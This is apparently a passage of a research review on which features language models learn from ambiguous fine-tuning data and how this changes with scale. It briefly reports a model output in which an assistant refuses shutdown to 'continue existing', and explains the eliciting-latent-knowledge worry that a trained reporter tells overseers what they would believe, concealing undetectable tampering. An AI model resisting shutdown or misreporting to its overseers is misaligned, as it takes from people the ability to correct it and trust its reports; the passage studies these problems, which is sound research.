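Developers often fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, where the model produces text and a reward replaces the label. Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They gave the smallest GPT-2 model the beginnings of film reviews, with short prefixes that carried the intended feature, the cue, both or neither. The model received a high reward for continuing positively if the intended feature was present and negatively if it was absent. A separate sentiment classifier computed the reward.

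The table shows how large a share of counterexamples the model needed to earn a high reward on prompts with only the cue:

| Intended feature | Cue | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | "-" prefix | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prefix begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$" after any "#" | "#" | 1.33 | none |
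| "$" before any "#" | "#" | 1.58 | none |
| "-" prefix | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The first and last rows are the clearest comparison because they use the same two features with their roles reversed. The model learned to use the prefix whether or not it was the intended feature, unless half of the training examples contradicted it.

Models that avoided the cue did not always learn the intended rule. Training never included prompts with only the intended feature, and on these prompts more counterexamples clearly helped only in the task with ratings. One likely reason is that the training data, even with counterexamples to the cue, also fit a third rule, which is to write positively only if the intended feature and the cue are both present. In the task with the lowest ratio, a high share of counterexamples also made the reward fall sharply on prompts with both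 features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negatively whatever the prompt.

The trend also appeared in GPT-2 Large and in a second task with toxic text. However, it is based on only a few feature pairs, and the researchers discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. They measured extractability only in the smaller model, so the GPT-2 Large results do not show whether extractability changes with size.

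### Several shortcuts at once

Real datasets usually contain more than one cue. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on reading-comprehension questions that a model could answer in any of three ways: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, or choosing the only phrase of the right type, such as a date. Both models relied most on the first sentence, but their answers showed a mixture of shortcuts.

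Description length mostly predicted this preference. For BERT on the SQuAD dataset, it was 4.65 kilobits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked, 4.94 for the similar-sentence shortcut and 5.75 for the phrase-type shortcut. But RoBERTa still preferred the first-sentence shortcut, even though the similar-sentence shortcut had the shortest description (3.73 kilobits, compared with 4.22 for the first-sentence shortcut).

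In multiple-choice questions, the models at first relied more on the shortcut of counting how many words an answer shared with the text. Later in training, they relied more on a single word that tended to mark correct answers. A longer fine-tuning run may therefore leave a model relying on a different feature than a short run would, as in the calculation with noise.

Shinoda and colleagues also found that easier shortcuts needed a smaller share of counterexamples. This seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues, but the two studies used different criteria. Lovering and colleagues required nearly perfect performance, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for the share at which a model did equally well on examples where the shortcut worked and examples where it failed. That share also depends on how hard those examples are.

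### Linear readability before fine-tuning

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) give more direct evidence about linear probes. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each answer with a random word, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned all of a model's parameters on some places and their new labels, without revealing the connection to continents, and then tested it on other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris will also answer "crab" for Munich if it has learned to use the continent, but not if it has only memorized a word for each place. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so the test compares these two ways of fitting the same data.

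Before fine-tuning, a linear probe was used to predict the original answer from the model's activations. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy above a simple baseline correlated with the model's accuracy on the new examples after fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the subjects were in pre-training text.

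Recall was a weaker predictor, so a model can recall a set of facts well and still fail to generalize from them. The errors also fit the probe's readings. When a fine-tuned model output the wrong word, the continent that word stood for was more often among the probe's top answers than among the original model's top answers.

The probe read only the 16 directions along which the activations varied most. A continent readable only from less salient directions would have scored poorly, so the score reflects salience as well as readability. No surface cue in the experiment matched every label, so the results show that readable features generalize better than unreadable ones, but not that fine-tuning favors the more readable of two competing features. The correlations compare relations within each model, so they do not show that larger models generalize better.

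### Availability and predictivity

A network can rely more on an easily extracted cue than on the intended feature, even if the cue predicts the labels less well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two features and varied availability by changing how far each feature moved the input, much like salience in the calculation above.

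The intended feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the cue matched it in 85%. When the cue was 64 times as available as the intended feature, small networks relied on the cue more than an optimal classifier would. Deeper networks were more biased toward the cue, while linear networks were nearly unbiased. The linear result is consistent with the calculation for a linear head, because making a feature more available in these data increased its noise as well as its signal, and a fully trained linear head depends only on the ratio between the two.

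For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to the intended feature if

aₜ²μₜ² − aₛ²μₛ² > 0

where a is a feature's availability and μ increases with its predictivity. If both features are equally predictive, this reduces to the sign of aₜ² − aₛ². With predictivities of 90% and 85%, μ is 1.28 for the intended feature and 1.04 for the cue, so the network is more sensitive to the cue once the cue is about 24% more available.

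They also found causal evidence, though in image models. They trained classifiers on photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the background usually matched the type of bird. Making the background smaller, removing patches of it or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background didn't match, even when the background predicted the label just as well as before. A similar experiment in a language model would change the salience of a cue without changing its correlation with the labels.

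### Features that stay readable but unused

A model that relies on a spurious cue may still represent the intended feature well. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a classifier on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of test images was only 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model's worst-group accuracy was 94%, about the same as that of a model trained on balanced data.

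Retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced dataset fixes the model if the intended feature is linearly readable but has too little weight in the final decision. In a harder test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and the intended object in its bottom half. When the two halves were perfectly correlated in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the last layer gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, but it did not recover the harder distinction between cars and trucks. The network learned to represent that distinction too once 1% of the training images were counterexamples. An easy cue can therefore stop a network from learning a hard feature at all, at least if pre-training hasn't already made that feature available.

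In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found much the same in BERT on two tasks. In one, negation words were correlated with the label, and in the other, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims were. They compared ordinary training with methods designed to reduce reliance on such cues. These methods usually did better at first, but after the last layer was retrained, their advantage was never more than 1 or 2 percentage points. The methods had mostly changed the weights on existing features rather than improving the features.

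The choice of pretrained model mattered more for how well the intended feature could be read, but a model that represented the feature better did not always use it better. On a hair-colour recognition task where gender was the cue, ResNet-101, an older network, had the best worst-group accuracy before retraining, at 51%, even though ConvNeXt XLarge was more accurate overall. Similarly, truth could be easier to read from a larger language model without the model relying on it more after fine-tuning.

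Probing a fine-tuned model for the cue can be just as misleading. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Word overlap between the sentences was the cue. They measured how much a linear probe for overlap could compress its labels, so a higher value means a more extractable cue:

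| Model | Compression | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Debiasing method with the most extractable cue | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Debiasing made the model rely less on overlap but made overlap easier to extract. Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, and strengthening one debiasing method made the cue still more extractable. Perhaps a model has to detect a cue to discount it. Extractability after fine-tuning does not show which feature a model uses, although measuring it before fine-tuning may help predict this.

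### Three predictions for larger models

Suppose developers train a linear head to flag false statements, and every false statement in the training data both contains "not" and contradicts common belief. The head could then rely on any of these three features. The table gives invented saliences for a small model and three possible larger ones. In each row, the square of the largest salience exceeds the sum of the squares of the other two, so the feature with the largest salience determines the answer whenever the features disagree.

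| Model | Falsity | "Not" | Contradicts common belief | Feature that wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 1 | "Not" |
| Large, intended feature gains | 3 | 2 | 1 | Falsity |
| Large, all gain equally | 2 | 4 | 2 | "Not" |
| Large, another abstract feature gains more | 3 | 2 | 4 | Contradicts common belief |

If intended features become more accessible relative to surface cues with scale, larger models should learn fewer surface shortcuts and need fewer counterexamples to avoid them. Smaller models seem to store spelling about as readably as larger ones, which fits this prediction.

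If scaling makes all features more accessible by the same factor, model size should not change which rule a model learns in fine-tuning, although a larger model may learn it from fewer examples. The evidence on word identity fits this prediction, since word identity seems to become more accessible at about the same rate as truth.

If unintended abstract features also become more accessible with scale, larger models may learn wrong rules that are more coherent. Rewording a statement can reveal the mistakes of a model that relies on the word "not", but a model that relies on common belief would answer consistently across wordings and topics and fail mainly on popular misconceptions. It would pass a test that only distinguishes falsity from the presence of "not", because common belief and truth agree on most statements.

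## Whether larger models learn the intended rule from ambiguous data

The first of the three predictions is that larger models need fewer counterexamples to learn the intended rule, and the second is that size does not affect which rule they learn. The best evidence for the first comes from models that differ in how much text they were pre-trained on, not in their number of parameters. Comparisons between models of different sizes have more mixed results, and several of them test what models learn from a prompt, which is a different process from fine-tuning.

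### Linguistic and surface rules in RoBERTa

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how pre-training affects which of two rules a model learns when both fit the same data. They trained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, from scratch, with three versions at each of four data sizes (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words). They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

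They then fine-tuned every model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features were whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it is built like "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features were whether the sentence begins with "the", whether it contains "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether it is longer than a certain number of words, and whether it is in title case (capitalized like a headline).

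These simplified sentences show how one of the tasks works:

| Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats that eat mice are purring. | yes | yes | training |
| Cats that are eating mice purr. | no | no | training |
| Cats that eat mice are purring. | yes | no | counterexample or test |
| The cats that are eating mice purr. | no | yes | counterexample or test |

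The linguistic rule is always the intended one. In the fully ambiguous version of a task, the training data contain only the first two kinds of sentence. In other versions, counterexamples of the last two kinds replace 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%). The test sentences have structures that never occur in training, so a model can't succeed by recognizing a template.

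Warstadt and colleagues score each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule. A model that follows the linguistic rule on a share q of the test sentences in each class scores 2q − 1, so 75% gives 0.5.

Models with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples before the linguistic rule began to win:

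| Words of pre-training text | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1%, if any share is enough |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | results already mixed with none |

This pattern matches the first prediction. Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface rule.

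The choice also depended heavily on the surface cue, so surface features can differ greatly in how accessible they are. Most models ignored sentence length even when it fit every label, but they relied strongly on title case. One plausible reason is that capitals change the tokens of many words, whereas a model has to count to find the length. Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base usually ignored the presence of "the". When the task paired irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed 0.1% counterexamples to learn the linguistic rule, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%, and the models trained on 1 million words never learned it.

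### Why preference lags behind representation

Warstadt and colleagues also checked that the models represented each feature. They fine-tuned each model on one feature at a time, with no competing cue, and tested it on new kinds of sentence. Most models were nearly perfect on most features, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction. The main results exclude runs in which the model had scored below 0.7 on either of the two features.

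RoBERTa could learn every linguistic feature after at most 100 million words of pre-training, and some after 1 million. A regular preference for these features appeared only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the pre-training needed for this preference teaches the models which features matter, since they can extract them much earlier.

These checks mostly measure whether a feature is learnable, not how accessible it is, so the lag is not strong evidence against the accessibility account. A model that adjusts all its parameters on thousands of clean examples can reach a perfect score on a feature that was hard to extract at first. A linguistic feature could therefore keep getting easier to extract, relative to the cue, long after the model's score on the check is perfect. Lovering and colleagues' finding that relative extractability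 predicts the number of counterexamples makes this explanation plausible. But Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description length or train linear probes, so their results are consistent with the account but do not test it.

### More text is not the same as more parameters

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because all the models trained on 10 million words or more have 125 million parameters, and those trained on 1 million words have 45 million. The training sets of up to 1 billion words contained only Wikipedia and books, while RoBERTa-base was trained on 30 billion words that also included news and web pages. Some of its stronger preference for linguistic rules could come from that variety.

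More parameters may not have the same effect as more text. Li and Subramani found that word identity becomes harder to read as pre-training goes on but is easier to read in larger models. If a cue such as the presence of "the" behaves the same way, more pre-training would weaken it relative to the linguistic feature, while a larger model might represent both more clearly.

Later experiments vary model size, but each lacks something that Warstadt and colleagues' experiments had. For instance, Cruz and colleagues' results don't establish whether GPT-2 Large needed fewer counterexamples than the smallest GPT-2. Other studies cover a much wider range of sizes but examine pre-training, or correlations without an equally good competing rule.

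### Tracing outputs to training texts

If larger models generalize through more abstract features, a training text should affect their behaviour on texts that share its meaning and not just its words. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for this effect in four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if the developer added one more copy of a given text to the training data.

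For a training text z and an output that the model gives to some prompt, the estimate is

influence(z) = ∇log p(output | prompt) · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Each ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that text more probable. G describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If we ignore G, a training text has a large influence when the parameter change that makes it more probable also makes the output more probable. An influence of 0.1 means the extra copy would make the output about 11% more probable.

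The linear head from the earlier calculation shows what this has to do with salience. There, a training text with activation h pushes a new text with activation h′ towards its own label by an amount proportional to

h · h′ = aₜ²tt′ + aₛ²ss′

If the intended feature has a salience of 1 and the cue has a salience of 2, a training text that matches the new one only in the cue contributes −1 + 4 = 3, and one that matches it only in the intended feature contributes 1 − 4 = −3. If the intended feature's salience rises to 3, these contributions become −9 + 4 = −5 and 9 − 4 = 5. In this simple case, the most influential texts show which feature the model uses to generalize from one text to another.

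Grosse and colleagues computed how much each of at least 10 million training texts influenced a given output, then read the most influential ones. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it would like to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of tokens with this answer but had little to do with its subject. One was a news report about a government that had lost its majority and therefore had no right to continue existing. For the largest model, the most influential text came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer is sorry that the crew must leave.

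Other examples followed the same pattern. When the output was a joke about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the 50 most influential texts for the smallest model all contained keywords from it, such as the band name Nickelback, while those for the largest model were satire, fake news and parodies. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's list included a legal document about the clips that hold up an elevator, and the largest model's included worked solutions to other math problems.

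In the clearest test, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts with the most influence on an English output, translated the prompt and output into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same English texts again. Their influence almost disappeared in the smallest model but grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models represent a text's content in a way that depends less on its language.

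Larger models still depended on form, because training texts influenced them significantly only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the output. For example, a text that names George Washington before mentioning that he was the first President of the United States has almost no influence on the answer "George Washington" to a question about the first president. For simple facts, even the smallest model's most influential training texts often contained the relevant information, so the difference between sizes does not hold in every case.

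These results fit the first prediction but don't test it. The comparison relies mostly on reading the most influential texts for selected outputs. The method also describes small changes around a model's final parameters, so it would probably miss any large reorganization of the model's features during training. Although some of the outputs came from a fine-tuned assistant, Grosse and colleagues computed all influences in pre-trained models.

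### Accidental correlations in Tülu 3

The most direct evidence on fine-tuning at different sizes is less favourable to the first prediction. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers combine many fine-tuning datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Within a dataset, the behaviour often coincides with an accidental feature of the prompts, and the model may learn to respond to that feature.

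The researchers mainly studied Tülu 3, a set of assistants that the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and released with all of the training data. Tülu 3 sometimes answers with code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary, even if the question is unrelated to programming. One such formal word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

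Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and all three learned from the same example answers. Murray and colleagues tested three accidental correlations at each size:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian went with short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" went with code that had no introduction.
- Mathematical problems that began with a character's backstory went with a particular format of solution.

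They added each feature to prompts that lacked it and measured how much more often the associated behaviour appeared. All three models had learned all three correlations. The smallest model showed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. These results seem to fit the second prediction better than the first.

However, these correlations do not test which of two equally good rules a model learns. If nearly all the training answers in Malay are short, a model that gives short answers in Malay predicts the data better than one that ignores the language. Dropping this pattern would make a larger model's predictions worse, regardless of the pattern's relative accessibility. In another case, 93% of the answers to two-part mathematical problems ended with the phrase "I hope it is correct". When Murray and colleagues varied the share of training answers with this phrase, the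 rate at which the model produced it changed too. The model was reproducing an unwanted pattern in its training data, which is different from learning a shortcut instead of the intended rule when both fit the data equally well.

Another of their examples is much closer to the statements about Paris. About 250 training prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. The intended feature is the question's false assumption, and the cue is the question's form. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did.

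Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining models on different mixtures of data. The models wrongly rejected fewer true inventions when the data had fewer of the misleading examples, or when the researchers added questions about true inventions with correct answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions. The rest of the dataset that contained these prompts teaches the model to push back against users in general. Leaving it out also reduced the errors, so the form of the question was not the only influence. However, the researchers compared model sizes only on the other three correlations, and testing this one would have been more informative.

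More capable assistants also make such mistakes. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, whether 2 + 5 = 7, trying each of several wordings 20 times. It wrongly answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Its answer depended on the wording even though it almost certainly had the information it needed.

An automated search for prompts that cause unjustified contradictions succeeded in 52% of its final attempts on Haiku 4.5, 39% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 9% on Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. For prompts that cause unnecessary computer code, the rates were 28%, 15% and 32%. The contradiction rates suggest that scale helps, but the code rates do not. Anthropic does not publish the training data or sizes of these models, so neither result can isolate the effect of size.

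### Shortcuts in prompts

A model can also pick up a rule from a few labelled examples in its prompt (in-context learning). No parameters change, so the earlier calculations about how training finds a rule do not apply directly. Instead, the rule depends on which pattern the model detects in the examples and treats as relevant. Larger models are generally better at detecting such patterns, which could make them more sensitive to a cue as well as to the intended feature.

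Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, report that larger models do rely more on shortcuts in prompts. They gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled examples and attached an irrelevant word or sentence to every example with a certain label. They then attached it to test examples with a different label and measured the drop in accuracy. They also tried extraction tasks, such as finding a film director's name, in which special characters or words marked the answer in the examples and a wrong answer in the test. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for the OPT models, over four classification datasets in the first two columns and two extraction datasets in the last:

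| Model | Classification, added word | Classification, added sentence | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| OPT, 2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| OPT, 13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

The averages only partly support the claim. The added word reduced the largest model's performance about twice as much as the others', but the effect of the added sentence hardly changed with size. On the extraction tasks, the two larger models lost less accuracy than the two smaller ones, although Tang and colleagues describe an inverse trend there too.

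A drop in accuracy can also be misleading, because a model that could not do the task to begin with may lose little accuracy without being robust. On one set of film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 started at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and lost only 0.2 points when the added word pointed to the wrong label. GPT-2 Large started at 63% and lost 51 points.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring which of two features a model follows when they predict different labels. The researchers prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen examples that fit both an intended feature and an alternative. When the intended feature was whether a review was positive, both versions usually followed it and ignored cues such as length or punctuation. On harder tasks, such as judging whether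 one sentence follows from another, the base version tended to follow shallow cues, while the instruction-tuned version followed the intended feature.

With the reviews excluded, the base version followed the intended feature on 39.5% of the conflicting examples and the tuned version on 59.1%. The two versions also differ in their pre-training data, so tuning may not be the whole cause. Someone comparing a small base model with a large tuned one could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of size. The tuned version may have been trained on similar tasks, in which case its preference reflects familiarity with the task as much as the accessibility of the feature.

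### Cues that only larger models can read

Some cues mislead a model only if it can interpret them. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tests four Qwen3 models on prompts with two conflicting pieces of information. For instance, a calendar entry marked as current puts a meeting in Room B, while an outdated note puts it in Room A. The prompts contain no labelled examples, so the experiment tests which evidence a model trusts, not which rule it learns.

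The first two rows of the table show how often each model followed the outdated note. The last two show how much two features of the note changed that rate, averaged over all combinations of the note's date, position, label and source:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Note made to look as current as possible | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
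| Effect of a later date on the note | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Effect of placing the note first | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

A plain note misled only the smallest model, which was also the only one to follow the note more often when the note came first. The two larger models were much more sensitive to the date, and a note dated one day later than the calendar entry was enough for them to follow it. They also did well when Hu and Ramachandran asked them directly about the dates. The researchers think larger models follow the date more because they read it more accurately, but point out that the models also differ in other ways.

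Marking the correct entry as authoritative also helped the larger models more. It reduced reliance on a newer-looking note by 0.42 in the 4B model and 0.33 in the 8B model, but by 0.06 or less in the two smaller ones. Llama models showed a similar but less regular pattern. The effect of a later date was 0.06 in the 1B model, 0.53 in the 3B model and 0.41 in the 8B model.

Trusting the note with the later date is a defensible policy, but it fails here because the experimenters put a false date on an outdated note. The larger models' mistake is therefore closer to relying on common belief instead of truth than to relying on the word "not". If the same thing happens in fine-tuning, larger models might avoid cues such as position but become more likely to learn a rule based on which date is later. Scaling would then help or hurt depending on which cue fits the labels.

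### Measuring accessibility and behaviour together

A proper test of the accessibility account would take models of several sizes, measure the relative accessibility of two features before fine-tuning, and then check which feature each model uses afterwards. None of these studies does both. Warstadt and colleagues carefully measured which rule models chose but did not measure accessibility, and Murray and colleagues compared behaviour at three sizes without probing the models.

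Mehri and Schütze come closest, because they measured both linear readability and generalization after fine-tuning in models of several sizes. Their measurements might show whether a relation that is more readable in the larger of two related models also generalizes better there. But they did not include a competing cue, so the measurements would not show how accessibility relates to the choice between an intended feature and a cue.

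The questions about inventors would be a good test of that choice. Researchers could probe the three Llama 3.1 base models for whether a question assumes something false and for whether it has the form "When did this person invent that?". They could then fine-tune each model on the same questions with false assumptions and count how often it rejects questions with true ones. The test should include only inventions that the smallest model can match to their inventors. Otherwise, a larger model might do better only because it has learned more history. If accessibility determines the rule, models should wrongly reject fewer questions as falsity becomes more accessible relative to the form of the question. Two models with the same relative accessibility should make about the same number of wrongful rejections, even if one is fifty times the size of the other.

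## Training on flawed labels

When people label training data, what the labeller would say is an unintended feature that matches every label, including the mistaken ones. It is also abstract, because predicting someone's judgement requires understanding both the text and the person. If larger models represent people's judgements more clearly, as in the third prediction above, they could become more likely to repeat their labellers' mistakes.

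### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has a predictor, which takes a plan and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To forecast that video, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases that people can judge with confidence.

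Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so they have the same loss. If a plan involves tampering no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Any mistakes in the training labels give the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces them.

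Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they describe what could happen, not what is likely. They argue that a human simulator needs a model of how people reason, whose complexity does not depend on the predictor's size. A direct translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, which may get more complicated as the predictor grows. Training that favours simple reporters could then produce a translator for a small predictor and a simulator for a large one.

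On the other hand, the predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond. A translator can reuse that computation, while a simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning for each question. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a penalty on computation would therefore favour the translator. The saving would be especially large if the truth were linearly accessible, because the reporter could then read it with a single weighted sum.

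### Both features can become more salient

The labeller's mistakes affect the earlier linear head as counterexamples do, except that they count against the truth instead of a cue. If the truth t and the labeller's judgement j have saliences aₜ and aⱼ, and the labeller is wrong on a share e of the examples, the early score on an input with t = 1 and j = −1 is proportional to

(1 − 2e)aₜ² − aⱼ²

Suppose the labeller is wrong 10% of the time. In a small model where the truth has salience 1 and the labeller's judgement has salience 0.5, the result is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the head follows the truth. In a larger model where both saliences are 2, the result is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, so the head follows the labeller even though the truth is more salient than in the small model. After long training without noise, both models would end up following the labeller, because the labeller's judgement fits every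 label.

Language models seem to represent other people's beliefs separately from the truth. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes that read both what a story character believes and the actual state of affairs, although the activations favoured the actual state. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes later work in which probes for others' beliefs become more accurate as models grow, and fine-tuning helps even more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also describing later work, adds that irrelevant changes to the prompt disturb the representation of a character's belief but hardly affect that of the actual state.

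Both features therefore seem to gain from scale, but these results do not show which gains faster. A labeller is also harder to model than a story character, because the story reveals what the character saw, while a model has to infer a labeller's blind spots from the labels or from what it learned in pre-training.

### A weaker model as the labeller

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the problem into an experiment by using a small model as the labeller. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

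PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if the flawed labels work as well as correct ones.

One of the smaller experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used image classifiers. The supervisor, AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. A linear probe on a newer network, a ResNet-50, reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 4.1/7.1, or 58%. A probe on a stronger network reached 64.2% and 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. The stronger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap, so a PGR that falls with size does not necessarily mean that larger students do worse.

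The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude:

| Task | PGR | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% for small gaps | Falls |
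| Human preferences between chatbot answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little |

On the benchmarks, the students did much better with an extra loss term that rewarded confidence in their own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the extra term could reduce performance when the supervisor and student were close in size.

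### How far students copy mistakes

With unlimited data, a student trained to match the labels should end up reproducing all of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large. The student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping when true accuracy peaked, which requires correct labels to identify, raised the PGR by 15 percentage points on the benchmarks and about 5 on human preferences. Similarly, when the truth is more salient, the linear head's predictions match the truth early in training and the labeller later.

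Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models have trouble fitting the errors of other models. But every benchmark question had only two possible answers, so a student that rejected a wrong label was always right. Larger students could therefore have agreed less often because the supervisor's mistakes were harder for them to predict, or just because the correct answers were easier for them to identify.

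Fine-tuning on flawed labels also made correct answers more linearly accessible. On a subset of the benchmarks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy before any fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, new probes reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. The new probes were also more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found with bird photographs. However, the probes read only the final layer, so part of the gain may come from fine-tuning moving information there that was already readable in the middle layers.

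### Making the labeller easier to predict

Supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students with very different accuracy, depending on the kind of mistakes in their labels. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used a single model's activations on science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe that used only some of the activation entries, and the student was a probe that used all of them, so it could copy the supervisor exactly. The student did hardly any better than the supervisor. When the same share of labels was wrong at random, the student did much better. When the labels contained both kinds of mistake, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy roughly matched what the supervisor's had been before the random errors were added.

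A more extreme experiment added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This made the supervisor's answer trivial to read without changing the labels or the size of the student. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. This is good causal evidence that the accessibility of a competing feature affects what fine-tuning teaches. But putting the label in the prompt is such a large change that the experiment can't show how much a modest increase in accessibility would matter.

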